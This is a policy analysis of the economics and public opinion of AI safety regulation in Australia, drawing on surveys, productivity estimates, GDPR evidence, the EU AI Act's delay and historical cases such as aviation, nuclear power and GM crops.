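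More than half of Norwegians trusted AI, a fairly high share for a rich country. Norway also had the highest share of people who knew of AI rules among advanced economies, at 32 per cent, and most Norwegians had confidence in their government's use of AI. A government that wanted similar levels of trust would have to earn that confidence as well as write rules.

### Fear as a basis for regulation

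The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* challenge the idea of regulating to raise trust. The centre, part of the American technology policy think tank ITIF, was responding to Australia's 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails. It argued that public fear may not reflect AI's actual risks, and that new technologies tend to follow a "tech panic cycle" in which alarm rises with media coverage and fades as people get used to the technology. It also said that once a country has baseline regulation, more rules don't necessarily increase trust or adoption, but experience with the technology does.

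Fifth Quadrant's *The AI Trust Index*, a survey of 1,000 Australians, reports that people who actively used AI trusted it much more than those who didn't. The firm concluded that using AI leads people to trust it, not the reverse. But people who already trusted AI were probably more likely to try it, so the survey can't settle which came first. Trust also fell between 2022 and 2024 as millions more people gained experience of AI, which is hard to explain if familiarity reliably produces trust. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that people with good personal experiences of AI still worried about its effects on society.

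The evidence is mixed on whether people want rules because they know little about AI. In the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey, Australians with a general understanding of AI were 39 per cent more likely to support regulation than those with little or no knowledge. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found more support among people who knew more, but Gillespie and colleagues found that people with AI training were less likely to think regulation necessary. Some of the worry about AI also comes from experience, since two in five people in Gillespie and colleagues' survey said they had experienced or observed harm from it, such as a loss of privacy or inaccurate results.

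The centre may be right that extra rules stop helping beyond a certain baseline, but Australia might still be below it, since only 30 per cent of Australians thought current safeguards were adequate. The centre gives no figure for the baseline.

The centre's best example is Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia introduced in 2016 to recover welfare payments. The scheme sent out more than 700,000 debt notices, of which 470,000 were wrong. The centre argues that the fault lay with an unlawful policy and a lack of supervision, so rules aimed only at AI would have missed it. This is a fair criticism of rules that apply only to software above some technical threshold. But the centre's remedy was human oversight, legal checks and clear accountability, which a government would also have to put into rules. The centre and supporters of AI regulation therefore disagree partly about whether those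 rules should mention AI.

The objection is strongest as advice on what a rule should contain. A minister can learn from a poll that people are worried, but not whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. However, the centre's alternative of regulating only risks backed by evidence has the same weakness as waiting for demonstrated harm, since both would rule out acting early on many frontier risks.

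### Japan's 2025 law

Japan's government used reasoning close to Charlton's when it proposed an AI law in 2025. It said that many people were uneasy about AI, and that the country lagged in developing and using it. The law parliament passed that May aims mainly to promote AI. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister, asked companies to cooperate with government policy, and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but contains no fines.

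A few months before the law passed, the Melbourne survey found that 28 per cent of Japanese people were willing to trust AI and 23 per cent thought safeguards were adequate, both among the lowest figures of any country. These figures would make a useful baseline, but higher use in Japan since then would not show that the law had worked, because use has also been rising in countries without such a law. A fair test would compare the change in Japan with the change in similar countries and establish whether Japanese users had heard of the law. Even a good result would be little evidence about the effect of strict duties, since Japan's law imposes few.

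### Which rules win consent

A government that wanted to improve public opinion of AI would probably address other concerns before frontier models. Respondents to the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey wanted government to deal first with privacy and control of personal data, jobs and workers' rights, and misinformation. When the Safe AI Campaign asked Australians to name AI's biggest risk in their own words, 22 per cent mentioned jobs, 15 per cent misinformation and 15 per cent privacy. Ten per cent mentioned loss of control or AI with the wrong goals, down from 12 per cent in August.

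People's views on jobs can also change how much regulation they want. In 2024 and 2025, researchers surveyed 24,493 people in 11 richer countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and South Korea, and Social Europe published the results. Majorities in every country supported an independent authority for generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. The researchers also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, in three situations. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when AI also created new jobs.

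So a government could reduce the demand for strict rules on workplace AI by ensuring that new jobs appeared, without making any model safer. Sharing the profits might also reduce it. In Progress, a British Labour publication, Liam Byrne cites King's College London polling in which 65 per cent of people expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while 7 per cent expected them to be shared fairly. He proposes a public wealth fund that would pay citizens some of the returns from AI. The fund could do more for public acceptance of AI than any testing requirement, but owning shares in AI companies does nothing to stop someone misusing their models. It might even give voters a financial reason to oppose costly safety rules.

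The gap between popular rules and rules on frontier risks is smaller when pollsters ask about specific dangers. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, 68 per cent of Australians were very or moderately concerned that AI could become conscious and surpass people's ability to control it, compared with 77 per cent for job losses, 72 per cent for copyright and 69 per cent for AI's use of energy and water. Eighty-four per cent were concerned about criminal misuse and cybercrime, which ranges from ordinary scams to attacks on hospitals. The British poll found that 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing.

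People would therefore probably accept rules on frontier models, even though they rarely ask for them first. But a government has little reason to expect such rules to increase trust or use much. Suppose it can pass only one AI bill this year. A bill to protect workers and personal data addresses what most voters mention, while a bill requiring developers to test whether their models could help make biological weapons addresses a danger that few bring up unprompted. A minister whose only reason for supporting safety rules was Charlton's argument about trust would choose the first.

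The Australian surveys came before the Medicare breach became public in September 2026, and the 11-country study is older still. Such incidents may have led people to rank frontier risks higher among their concerns. If so, people would begin to support frontier rules only after something had gone wrong, which is a poor way to prevent harms so severe that a country must avoid even one.

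## What safety rules cost and what they return

If safety rules persuade more Australians to use AI, as Charlton argues, the country gains income only when the extra use is worth more than the rules cost. Economists have estimated AI's value to Australia many times, but there are few estimates of what duties on frontier developers would cost. Most evidence on cost comes from rules about employment and personal data, which apply to far more companies than those duties would.

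### How much AI could add to Australia's income

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) is publicly funded and sets out its assumptions most fully. The commission, an independent adviser to the Australian government, thinks AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over the next decade. This is a yearly amount, not a ten-year total. The commission expects labour productivity to be about 4.3 per cent higher by the end of the decade, and applies that gain to one year's national output of A$2.67 trillion. If the gain built up evenly to A$116 billion in the tenth year, the ten-year total would be about A$640 billion.

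The commission assumes that AI could help with 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, and that using it will be profitable in 70 per cent of those, or 14 per cent of all tasks. It expects AI to make those tasks 16.4 per cent more productive, counting savings on equipment and offices as well as labour. Multiplying 14 per cent by 16.4 per cent gives a gain of 2.3 per cent across the economy. Companies also invest more when they become more productive, which raises the commission's estimate to 4.3 per cent.

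The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose method the commission adapted, thought AI would be profitable in only 23 per cent of suitable tasks and would help less in each one. He estimated a gain of 0.53 per cent, compared with the commission's 2.3 per cent. Other studies that the commission reviewed estimate gains as high as 13 per cent. Converted to dollars in the same way, the estimates range from about A$25 billion to A$650 billion a year. Rules that cost A$3.5 billion a year would offset 14 per cent of the lowest figure and about half a per cent of the highest.

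Technology companies backed several of the other estimates. The Tech Council of Australia's *Australia’s Generative AI opportunity* (2023), a joint report with Microsoft, puts the yearly gain by 2030 at A$45 billion if adoption is slow, A$75 billion if it is moderate and A$115 billion if it is fast. Seventy per cent of the value comes from higher labour productivity, 20 per cent from better work and 10 per cent from new products. OpenAI backed a report that put the gain at up to A$142 billion a year, according to Information Age's *OpenAI spruiks $142b AI opportunity for Australia*. Wider use of AI accounts for A$112 billion of that, and most of the rest depends on Australia building an AI industry and exporting its products. Google's *How AI Can Unlock New Opportunities for Australians* (2025) promotes the consultancy Public First's estimate of A$240 billion.

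A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in high estimates of its economic benefits. The University of Sydney's *Big tech says AI could boost economy* (2025) criticises another OpenAI estimate, of A$115 billion a year, for its claim that Australia is less productive than America because it invests too little in digital technology. The estimate included no evidence for this claim and left out other causes, such as the two countries' different mix of industries.

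Two newer estimates come from companies that do not sell frontier models: CommBank, one of Australia's largest banks, and EY, a consultancy that helps clients use AI. CommBank's *AI can lift Australia's growth* (2026) suggests that economies that use AI deeply could raise labour productivity by 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year. Over a decade that compounds to between 8 and 10 per cent, about twice the commission's figure. EY's *AI productivity gains could deliver up to $116bn boost to Australia’s economy* (2026) estimates a boost of A$95 billion to A$116 billion by 2036. The upper figure matches the commission's, but this is weak confirmation because EY aligned its assumptions with the commission's. The range is narrow because EY's low and high cases only lower or raise the central productivity gains by 10 per cent.

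None of these figures isolates the effect of trust. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, which argues for an Australian AI Act, divides the Tech Council's fast-adoption figure by its slow one and calls the result a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". But the Tech Council listed many other things that affect the pace of adoption, including AI's usefulness to businesses, worker training, and the cost of fitting AI into existing systems. The gap between slow and fast adoption is A$70 billion a year, so trust would be worth up to A$7 billion a year if it accounted for a tenth of the gap, and A$700 million if it accounted for a hundredth.

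### What broad business rules have cost

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses that threshold to study how regulation affects invention. A company with 48 workers that develops a better product may need to hire more people, which would bring it under the stricter rules. It therefore has less reason to develop the product than a company with 20 workers, which has room to grow before reaching the threshold.

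Aghion and colleagues found that the share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees. Companies normally innovated more when demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

They then built a model of the whole economy and estimated that the rules reduced innovation by about 5.4 per cent and left the public with a loss equivalent to 2.2 per cent of total consumption. They observed the fall near the threshold, but the national figures also depend on their model. They argue in VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* that the usual estimates of regulatory cost are too low because they leave out lost innovation.

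Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is a closer parallel to AI rules. It limits what companies can do with personal data and gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data held about them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

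The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study. This decline is important because losing a third of all apps would matter little if nobody used them.

GDPR offers a partial test of Charlton's argument, because European governments also hoped that protection would make people more willing to use digital services. The law did make apps less intrusive, but Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run it would cut both total app use and consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third. Any increase in people's willingness to use apps was too small to make up for the apps they lost. The estimate comes from a model, and Janßen and colleagues leave open how much the extra privacy was worth.

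The Productivity Commission collected other results on GDPR. One study found that venture investment in European technology companies fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States. Another found that European companies cut their stored data by 26 per cent relative to American ones. Comparing Europe with the United States helps rule out causes that affected both, such as a worldwide fall in investment. But many American companies also had to comply with GDPR, so the true effect could be larger. Most of the evidence covers only the first few years, so the effect could have since faded as companies adapted.

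Findings differ on which innovations suffer. Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules discouraged only minor improvements, and that companies which did innovate tended to aim for bigger breakthroughs. A study of GDPR cited by the commission found a shift from products new to the market towards smaller improvements. Neither result reliably predicts how duties on frontier developers would affect AI research.

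### Are duties on frontier developers similar?

French labour law and GDPR affect a great many companies, and many of the apps that left Google's store probably came from small developers. New York's frontier law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds an accounting tool on another company's model would have no duties under that law. The start-up might even save money if the model's developer had already tested for some of the dangers that worry the start-up's customers.

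Large companies can also spread the cost of compliance over more sales. A survey cited by the Productivity Commission found that companies with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million preparing for GDPR. That is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets New York's threshold, and much less for the largest developers. In another survey, the biggest companies spent less than 0.02 per cent of their revenue on privacy, while the smallest spent at least 0.5 per cent.

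The commission estimates that about 10,000 larger Australian businesses together spend roughly A$2 billion a year complying with the Privacy Act, which gives a sense of what a broad digital law can cost. The figure is rough because the commission took costs from an international survey of companies that were unusually active on privacy, then divided them by five to represent ordinary Australian companies. It admits that the choice of five was "somewhat arbitrary". Without that adjustment, the estimate would be about A$9 billion.

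If ten frontier developers each spent an extra A$10 million a year to meet Australian duties, the total would be A$100 million, one-twentieth of the lower Privacy Act estimate of A$2 billion. The A$10 million figure is invented, but each developer would have to spend A$200 million to reach that estimate. Foreign developers would bear the cost at first, though they could pass some of it on to Australian customers.

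The French study is still a useful warning about thresholds. A developer whose revenue might double in a year is unlikely to turn down sales just to stay below $500 million. But if the rules applied above a certain amount of computing power, a developer might train a model just below the limit. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous the larger model would have been.

Compliance spending also excludes delay, which could be the largest cost. If AI's annual contribution to Australia grows steadily to A$116 billion over a decade, it rises by about A$1 billion each month. A rule that made every new model arrive a month late would cost the country about A$1 billion a year, ten times the hypothetical compliance bill. The loss could be much larger if a developer decided not to release its models in Australia at all. Requiring a regulator's approval before each release could easily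 cause such delays, but requiring developers to report incidents would not.

### When rules can pay for themselves

Michael Porter, a business economist at Harvard, argued in the 1990s that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive. A factory that has to cut its waste may find it was throwing away valuable chemicals. Economists distinguish a weak version of this idea, in which rules lead companies to innovate, from a strong version, in which the innovation earns them more than they spend on complying.

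Jaffe and Palmer (1997) tested the idea on American manufacturing. Industries with higher compliance costs later spent more on research, but there was little sign that they obtained more patents. Ambec and colleagues (2013) reviewed two decades of work and found fairly clear support for the weak version and mixed evidence for the strong one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) also concluded that environmental rules encourage cleaner technology, but the benefits to regulated companies do not appear large enough to cover the costs.

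The usual objection to the strong version is that a profit-seeking company should find the wasted chemicals without being told to. One answer is that managers are busy and miss things. For AI, a better answer is that developers who take longer to make their agents reliable may lose customers to faster rivals. A rule that binds every developer removes that risk, and customers get agents they can trust with more valuable tasks.

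That is plausible for problems that customers would notice, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files, but less so for biological weapons. A model's refusal to help with a pathogen doesn't make a hospital any better at scheduling operations, so a rule against that danger probably has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

A rule has to do much less for Charlton's argument about certainty to hold than for Porter's argument to hold. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) measured uncertainty about government policy from newspaper coverage and found that it is associated with lower investment and hiring in industries that depend heavily on policy, such as defence and health care. Their measure covers policy in general, not AI rules specifically.

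Companies told the Productivity Commission something similar about AI. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect that was dampening investment. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know what had happened to the government's proposed guardrails, when they might apply, and who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. Montu, a company that uses AI in health care, said unclear liability made it hesitate. It thought the lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own", but feared that an overly cautious rule would slow patients' access to care.

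These companies chose to make submissions, so they may not be typical. Their complaints also do not show whether Australia should have more rules or fewer. The commission, which wants AI-specific rules only as a last resort, uses the complaints to warn about the threat of regulation. But the government could have answered MYOB's questions either by passing a clear law or by clearly abandoning the proposal.

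A company might prefer a known rule to the chance of having none. Suppose it can invest A$10 million in a product that will earn A$12 million without regulation, A$11 million under a mild rule and A$7 million under a harsh one. If it knows the mild rule is coming, it invests. If it sees an equal chance of no rule and the harsh rule, it expects to earn A$9.5 million and does not invest. The mild rule costs the company A$1 million compared with no rule, but the company still builds the product.

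Legal certainty in one country may not be enough for companies that also sell abroad. Three economists at Aston University, writing for Inforrm, argue that firms will hesitate to build products that might be illegal in some of their markets. They offer no measurements, but the point matters for Australia, which buys most of its AI from companies that also have to satisfy California and the European Union. A duty that copies an existing foreign one adds little cost or uncertainty for these companies.

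Rules can also create customers for the companies that check AI systems. In 2024 Britain's technology department estimated that 524 British companies sold AI assurance, employed more than 12,000 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in it. The department thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035.

Not all of that is a return on safety rules. The money British banks pay to have their AI checked is income for the checkers but a cost to the banks, so the payment itself doesn't make the country richer. The country is better off only if the checks improve the AI or prevent harm that would have cost more, or if the checkers sell their services abroad.

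### Europe's decision to delay part of its AI Act

The European Union decided in 2026 to delay part of its AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024, with its requirements set to apply in stages. Most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in law enforcement or built into cars and toys, were due to apply in August 2026 or August 2027.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the changes in November 2025. It gave competitiveness as a general aim, but the specific problem it identified was that preparations were late. Some countries had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The Commission warned that these delays would raise compliance costs and slow innovation. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), which sets out the concerns of European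 AI start-ups, pointed out that even standards published in early 2026 would leave companies only a couple of months to prepare.

The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the duties for high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments added two new bans and did not change rules already in force. Those rules included the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since 2025, so Europe postponed rules that mostly address everyday harms and kept those closest to frontier risks.

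The promised savings were modest. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised up to €5 billion by 2029 from a wider package that also covered data and cybersecurity. The Commission estimated that the AI changes alone would save €297 million to €433 million. Even if companies saved the higher amount every year, it would be about 0.002 per cent of the European Union's annual output of roughly €18 trillion. The larger hope was that simpler rules would encourage innovation, but the Commission did not estimate the value of that benefit.

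The European Commission also did not carry out a full impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the estimates count savings and ignore costs. One proposal would save companies €222.75 million a year by dropping their duty to make sure their staff understood AI. Governments would encourage training instead, but the estimates appear to include no cost for this. Companies that had already spent money preparing for the August 2026 deadline gained nothing from the delay. The centre also doubts that European businesses would benefit most from looser rules, since foreign companies dominate the market.

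It is too early to measure the delay's effect on growth. The postponed duties had never applied, so companies are in the same legal position in December 2026 as a year earlier. Any effect so far must come from investors who expected the rules to start in August and changed their plans because of the delay.

The available data would make even that hard to detect. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows how much a few deals can distort European investment figures. IT infrastructure took 65 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from investors in one country. Among EU members alone, infrastructure's share was 28 per cent. One index of AI activity was negative in the typical country from 2021 to 2023, then rose strongly in 2024, the year the AI Act came into force. The boom that followed ChatGPT is a much more likely cause of that rise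 than the Act. If the index rises again after the 2026 delay, it will be similarly hard to show that the delay was the cause.

A better test would compare European companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for police forces, with those whose products the delayed rules never covered. If investment in the two groups followed similar trends before November 2025 and then rose faster in the first group, the delay would be a reasonable explanation.

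### How much extra adoption would cover the cost

If safety rules reduced Australia's yearly gain from AI of A$116 billion by 3 per cent, or about A$3.5 billion, A$112.5 billion would remain. Extra adoption would then have to raise the remaining gain by about 3.1 per cent to make up the loss. This percentage is slightly higher than 3 because it applies to a smaller amount. In general, if rules reduce the gain by a share *c*, the remainder must grow by *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) to restore it.

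The Productivity Commission's method converts this into an adoption rate. The Commission assumes that companies will use AI in 70 per cent of suitable tasks. If each extra task is worth as much as the others, a 3.1 per cent rise means using AI in 72.2 per cent of them. The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

| Yearly cost of the rules | Share of the A$116 billion gain | Rise needed in the remaining gain | Suitable tasks that must use AI |
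|---|---|---|---|
| A$100 million (ten developers at A$10 million each) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 70.1% |
| A$2 billion (lower Privacy Act estimate) | 1.7% | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| A$3.5 billion | 3.0% | 3.1% | 72.2% |
| A$9 billion (upper Privacy Act estimate) | 7.8% | 8.4% | 75.9% |
| A$29 billion | 25.0% | 33.3% | 93.3% |

At a cost of A$2 billion or A$3.5 billion, the rules would pay for themselves if they led companies to use AI in one or two more of every hundred suitable tasks. That increase is small, but the rules have to cause it, and in the experiment on American managers, those told about AI regulation planned to use AI less. At A$29 billion, the rules would pay for themselves only if companies used AI almost everywhere it could help, which no gain in trust is likely to achieve.

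To reach its 70 per cent figure, the commission also assumed that companies will use AI wherever it is profitable. If they do, more trust or clearer liability adds nothing, because these can help only where companies would otherwise miss a profitable use. Small businesses may miss many such uses. In early 2025, 82 per cent of Australian companies with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33 per cent of those with fewer than five. But many of the smallest may lack time, money or a use for AI.

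People who worry about the cost of safety rules often have delay in mind, while supporters tend to think of paperwork. The difference matters more if AI is worth more than the commission expects, which is quite possible because most of its evidence came from older models. If the yearly gain were A$232 billion, twice the commission's estimate, a rise of only 1.5 per cent in that gain would cover a fixed compliance bill of A$3.5 billion. But a month's delay would cost about A$2 billion a year instead of A$1 billion. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the economic case for rules that developers can meet without delaying a release, and weakens it for rules that make Australians wait.

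The table leaves out any harm that the rules prevent, which may be most of the benefit of frontier duties. Even without any extra adoption, rules that cost A$100 million a year would break even if they cut the yearly chance of an A$10 billion cyberattack on Australia by one percentage point. If the rules delayed each model by a month, they would have to cut that chance by about eleven percentage points.

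## What happened when other technologies kept or lost public consent

Rules might also pay for themselves by preventing a backlash, as Charlton argues. This is true only if losing public consent can do lasting economic damage and rules can prevent that loss. Older technologies offer some evidence on both points. *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* (Matulionyte, 2026) compares Australia's new Office of AI with the coordinated approaches the government developed for civil aviation and genetics. Aviation and British embryo research grew under strict rules, but nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops lost public support in several rich countries despite strict rules.

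### Civil aviation

Until 1926 no American federal law required a pilot to hold a licence or an aeroplane to pass an inspection. Stunt pilots sold rides in surplus military planes, and crashes were common. Manufacturers and would-be airlines thought flying would never become a serious business unless passengers and investors could count on basic safety, so they asked Congress to regulate them. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, reportedly said theirs was the only industry that wanted to be regulated.

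The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 gave Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department the power to license pilots, certify aircraft, set traffic rules and investigate accidents. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and about 400,000 in 1930. Modern opinion polling didn't exist yet, so passenger numbers are the best available sign of what people thought of flying. The Act doesn't explain all of that growth. Government airmail contracts gave airlines a steady income, Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic made flying glamorous, and the planes got better.

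A 1931 crash shows more clearly how a regulator can protect an industry. A Fokker airliner with wooden wings broke up over Kansas, killing everyone on board, including the famous football coach Knute Rockne. Federal officials grounded that type of Fokker, airlines moved to all-metal planes, and passenger numbers kept growing. Because the government could ground one dangerous model, people had less reason to give up on flying.

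Airlines' customers were also the people most likely to die in a crash, so safer planes were a better product. AI is different when it endangers people other than the customer, as it would if someone used it to make a bioweapon. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for rules on everyday harms than for rules on frontier risks.

### British embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on what the law should allow. Her 1984 report recommended letting scientists study human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, but only with a licence from a new regulator, and making unlicensed research a crime.

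In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because its opponents used up the time available. Scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year and campaigned for the research alongside patients. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow it, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. Parliament's consent mattered most because it could have ended the work, though these votes weren't a poll of the public. Germany passed a law in 1990 that made embryo research a crime.

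British research continued, and Parliament and the regulator later allowed more of it. In 2015 MPs approved a treatment that uses a third person's DNA to prevent some inherited diseases. The following year the regulator let a London team edit the genes of embryos for research.

In its first 26 years as law, the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because until 2016 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for nearly that long. A limit on AI set just beyond the abilities of current models might also win consent by restricting developers very little at first, but they could reach it within months.

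A technology does not always need a law like this. American fertility clinics grew into a large industry without a federal regulator like Britain's. Embryo research was more exposed to politics. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for work that destroys embryos.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent in a 1977 CBS News poll to 46 per cent just after the accident. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors over the next few years, though they had other reasons too. Orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive.

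Regulators tightened their rules after the accident. One new rule required an emergency plan for the area around each plant, and because such a plan normally needed the help of state and local governments, the rule gave opponents something close to a veto. On Long Island, the county and New York's governor refused to take part in a plan for the Shoreham plant because they thought residents could not evacuate safely. The plant's owner had spent about $6 billion on it, but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had ever operated commercially.

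Stricter rules also made reactors more expensive to build. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that safety requirements were one of several causes of rising American costs, along with falling productivity on building sites. The history supports both the argument for regulation, that better rules before 1979 might have prevented the accident and the backlash, and the critics' argument that the rules adopted afterwards helped to price nuclear power out of the market.

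Japan had a nuclear regulator when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, but a parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. Reactors had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity, but by May 2012 all of them were offline. Only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Japan had to import more fuel, which contributed to its first annual trade deficit in three decades. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher electricity prices caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident itself did.

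Germany, which already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 after the Fukushima accident, and the last three in 2023. A stricter German safety rule could hardly have prevented the closures, because the accident happened in Japan. Australia could likewise regulate AI well and still lose public consent after a disaster elsewhere.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

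European law has required official approval for the release of GM organisms since the early 1990s. From 1996 British supermarkets sold clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well at first. But the same year, British ministers admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, after years of assurances that it was safe. American soya also began to arrive with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Supermarkets had stopped selling the purée by 1999.

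In response, the European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004, while it wrote stricter laws on assessment, labelling and tracing. Public opinion didn't recover. In the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, about six in ten people disagreed that GM food should be encouraged. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe. European farmers still grow only one GM crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. GM varieties make up more than 90 per cent of the maize and soya grown in the United States, which regulated GM crops mainly under existing laws.

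Many Europeans objected to genetically modified crops for reasons that a safety assessment doesn't cover, such as corporate control of seeds or the feeling that it is wrong to interfere with nature. Insect-resistant maize also benefited farmers and seed companies more than shoppers, unlike the cheap purée. The strict approval process might have made people more suspicious by suggesting that the crops were unusually dangerous, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the beef scandal.

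Europeans still use some GM crops. Their farmers feed animals on imported GM soya, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat and milk. AI could spread in the same way inside the software that banks and insurers use, whatever their customers think of it.

### Protests against American data centres

Most organised local opposition to AI targets data centres. Charlton's figures for blocked and delayed American projects match those in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covered two years. The pace has since risen sharply. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports another 45, worth $68 billion, in the following quarter.

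These totals overstate the real loss because they add delays to cancellations. Blocked projects made up 28 per cent of the value in the earlier report. If that share held in the first half of 2026, opponents stopped about $56 billion of projects and delayed about $142 billion. A developer that one county rejects may build in another, which would make the national loss smaller than the local one. Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk, so it has some reason to exaggerate that risk. But Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites a higher figure from the climate outlet Heatmap, with more than $260 billion of projects cancelled in 2026. Some of those may have failed for reasons other than protest.

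The data centre boom has continued. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that the largest American technology companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on data centres. But lenders have become more careful. *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, says American banks are checking local support and permits before they finance a project. It adds that Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule, though protest is just one possible cause of delay.

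On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. For one year the state will issue no environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, 2026). Four very large centres were already operating in the state, and developers had applied to build 39 more (Inside Climate News, *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*).

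New York had a smaller data centre industry to lose than some other states. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275. But Texas, which has a large industry, has also frozen some projects until it completes an audit, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). More than 530 counties and municipalities restrict or ban data centres.

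Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centres by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. A week after the midterms, Boise, Idaho, put a moratorium on "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one there.

New York's moratorium is some evidence against the claim that AI safety rules prevent a backlash. The state had already passed its RAISE Act on frontier developers, but the Act had not taken effect, so the claim was not fully tested. Still, Hochul's reasons for the moratorium were electricity bills, the grid, noise, land and water, none of which the RAISE Act would address.

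### What opponents object to

Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, told Bove that many people now see data centres as "the embodiment of AI" and that AI is what they oppose. A survey of 6,872 registered voters by the public affairs firm Milltown Partners supports his view. Attitudes to AI and big technology companies predicted opposition to data centres better than living near one did, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). Only 8 per cent of opponents lived near a data centre.

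When opponents of data centres explain their views in their own words, they mostly give reasons other than AI. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent opposed a local data centre, compared with 53 per cent who opposed a local nuclear plant. Half of the data centre opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. The blogger Andy Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that between 14 and 27 per cent mentioned AI. He admits that this result suits him, because he has long argued that people exaggerate the environmental harm. But the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of 3,200 Americans, found much the same, with "water", "resources" and "environment" the opponents' most common words.

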